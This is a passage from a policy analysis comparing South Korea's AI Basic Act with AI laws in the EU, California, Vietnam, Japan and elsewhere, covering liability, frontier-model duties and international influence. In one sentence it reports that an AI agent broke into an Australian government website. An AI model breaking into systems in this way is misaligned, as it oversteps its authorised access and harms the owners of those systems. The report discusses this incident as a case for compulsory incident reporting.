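Bang finds that responsibility passes from the AI company to the person who works with the system, and calls this a "liability lightning rod". For example, if a diagnostic tool misses a tumour and a busy doctor approves its result, a court might blame the doctor for failing to supervise the tool, even though the company designed it and knew more about its errors. A requirement for human oversight could then protect the company more than the patient.

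Bang concludes that the EU offers more legal certainty because it lists high-risk sectors and requires conformity assessments. This slightly overstates the contrast. The Korean Act also lists fields, and the uncertainty comes mainly from its second condition, that a system has a significant effect on people. In the EU, most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own products.

The study proposes a five-step model for South Korea. It would put the core criteria in the statute, review them regularly with oversight by the Assembly, phase in compulsory duties, and presume that companies comply if they meet certain standards. The last two would bring South Korea closer to the EU's approach.

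In comments the journal also published, one reviewer praised the study as systematic but regretted the lack of simple case studies. Another complained that it cited almost no scholarship on the EU AI Act, and Bang added fourteen works before publication. A third thought some recommendations needed better justification. These comments suggest that Bang's criticism of the Korean law is more reliable than the confidence Bang places in the EU's.

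### Who does most about the most powerful models?

"AI safety" often refers to the dangers of the most powerful models, and South Korea's claim to lead in that area is weak. The country has rules for such models, but MSIT does not appear to have confirmed that they apply to any existing model.

ZDNet Korea reported on 14 November 2026 that more governments are replacing voluntary safety measures with legal duties. The table combines that report with the start dates of the Korean, EU and Californian rules.

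| Jurisdiction | Status | Main duties for developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect models from cyberattack |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; protect employees who report dangers |
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, submit results to the minister |
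| New York | Starts in 2027; registration of companies has begun | Publish safety policies and reports on models; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Australia | Legislative plan | Undergo independent evaluation; report incidents to a new regulator |

In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government decided it had not received enough information and proposed making incident reports compulsory. A Korean-style rule might not have helped, because it would have applied only if the model behind the agent met all three of South Korea's conditions.

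California has a better claim than South Korea to lead in regulating powerful models. Many leading developers are based there, and its law requires them to publish how they manage risks. South Korean developers give their results to the minister, so journalists and outside researchers may never see them. But California's law covers only powerful models, not ordinary uses of AI such as hiring.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, yet its government has intervened more forcefully than Brussels or Seoul. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the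 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licence requirement. For a developer about to release a model, this probably matters more than anything in the Korean Act. Yet the American approach is a poor example for other countries, because it gives companies no clear rules to consult beforehand.

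China has no single AI law either, but it regulated generative AI in 2023, before the EU or South Korea passed its act. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, its rules cover training data, security assessments and content. Since September 2025 they have also required both visible and hidden labels on certain AI-generated content. China could therefore claim an early lead in binding rules for chatbots and deepfakes, but its controls on content make it an unlikely model for democracies.

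ITIF proposes a change that could strengthen South Korea's position. It argues that training compute does not reliably predict danger, so the law should drop its compute threshold and authorise the country's AI Safety Institute to test systems already in use. The institute would also track incidents and publish its findings. This would cover dangerous models that took less compute to train and give outsiders evidence they now lack. But tests after release come too late for some dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon, so it would be better to add them to the existing duties than to replace them.

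### Have other countries copied the Korean law?

Vietnam is the best case to examine because its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, five weeks after South Korea's. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* reports that the law draws on the experience of the EU and South Korea for security and resembles Japan's approach to promoting AI. The drafters therefore considered the Korean model but did not simply adopt it. Le (2026), in *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, quotes a Vietnamese official as saying that the law "ensures a higher safety level than South Korea's basic framework".

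Most of the visible borrowing in Vietnam's AI law is from Europe. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* describes three levels of risk and a set of prohibited practices. A system is high-risk if it could do significant harm to life, health, rights or national security, and medium-risk if people might not realise they are dealing with AI or its output. IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls the law a clear example of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other parts of the world. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* also finds substantial EU influence but says Vietnam borrowed selectively.

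Vietnam's AI law requires more of companies than South Korea's does. Companies must classify their own systems and notify the science ministry before deploying any that are medium- or high-risk. Both providers and deployers must label AI-generated images, video and audio, whereas South Korea exempts organisations that only use AI tools. But a stricter law does not always protect people better. Vietnam's broad bans cover forged material that threatens national security or public order. Le reports that in December 2025 Vietnam sentenced a journalist living in Berlin to 17 years in prison for anti-government posts, and that the indictment mentioned deepfakes of the country's leaders. South Korea's narrower law gives officials less opportunity to punish critics.

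Japan took a different course, although its lawmakers could have followed the Korean example, since Japan promulgated its AI Promotion Act in June 2025, five months after South Korea promulgated its own act. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the Japanese law lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicly identify companies that do not comply, but it sets no fines for private companies. Both countries want to promote AI by law, but that aim is common and does not show that Japan borrowed from South Korea.

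The Vietnamese official compared the law with Japan's on growth and with South Korea's on safety. The second comparison is awkward for Seoul because the Korean ministry's main purpose was to promote AI and the duties in the Korean law are mild.

The evidence of Korean influence in Latin America is no better so far. Park lists Brazil, Chile and Mexico among the countries considering horizontal rules, but the bills he cites from all three are older than the Korean Act.

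There is also a dispute about whether the Korean law itself reflects European influence. In IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, the commentator Hays argues that it shows no Brussels effect, because it deals with immediate concerns and avoids what he considers over-regulation in the EU. His argument is about how much the law demands, but a country can copy a law's structure while reducing its burdens, as South Korea largely did. If other countries adopt the Korean version, they will be spreading European ideas too.

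### A reference point or a warning?

South Korea's best chance of influence is with countries that want a general AI law but find the EU's too demanding. Junho Lee, a partner at the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told Mulrenan that the Act could become "a meaningful reference point" for other countries in the region that want to promote AI and protect citizens. Lee said this depended on the law working well, and that the most confusing issue was which businesses it covers. Eight months later, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the same firm, still described gaps in the definitions.

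심 reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has already praised South Korea's lenient first year as a reference case. 김 (2026), in *"같은 AI도 나라 바뀌면 다시 만들어야"…AWS가 짚은 규제 장벽*, identifies the speaker as Frederico Costa, AWS's head of AI policy for the Asia-Pacific region. At the same AI conference in Seoul, Costa also complained that differences between national rules make it harder for companies to expand abroad. A government that took his praise as advice would copy South Korea's grace period rather than its safety duties.

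Another American industry representative, Jonathan McHale of CCIA, a lobby group that includes Amazon, told Le that the EU and Korean laws both show how rushed implementation creates uncertainty and forces governments to issue clarifications later. The two remarks are compatible because companies disliked preparing without final rules but were glad that MSIT did not fine them for being unprepared.

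Park calls the Korean experience a "cautionary tale" and draws three lessons for countries that want a lighter version of the EU law. First, even a short law should state clearly what developers, sellers and deployers must each do, which the Korean Act left to MSIT's guidelines. Second, a law should get its flexibility from technical standards, not from vague wording about who owes duties to whom. Third, lawmakers should keep rules about the risks of AI systems separate from consumer rules about AI services.

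The first lesson is the most useful and would take little effort to follow. The second has a drawback, as the EU's late standards have just shown. A country that follows Park's advice should set a start date only once the standards are ready, or write basic duties that companies can meet without them.

ITIF is more favourable to the idea behind the Act. It credits South Korea with being the first country to combine a national AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in one statute, and it thinks the strategy and much of the promotion are sound. But a mistake in one part can damage the others. For example, a broad definition of AI does no harm in an article about research funding, but in an article on duties it can bring ordinary software under the rules. ITIF also warns that South Korea could lock in bad rules along with good policies.

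The parts of the law have proved fairly separable in practice. Since January 2026, the Assembly has changed the articles on public purchasing and training data but left the main duties alone. This answers part of ITIF's concern, but it also shows a weakness of the combined law, which is that lawmakers can easily agree to help the industry while leaving the disputed duties as they are.

International rankings do not settle whether South Korea is a leader, because they measure different things. MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026) reports the science ministry's summary of Stanford University's AI Index, which places South Korea second in the G20 for the number of AI-related laws passed from 2016 to 2025, regardless of what those laws require. According to an opinion piece in Herald Business, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries on democratic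 values and fundamental rights, moved South Korea to its second tier in its 2026 edition, the country's first time outside the top tier. Japan stayed in the top tier, partly because it signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, even though its own AI law has no fines.
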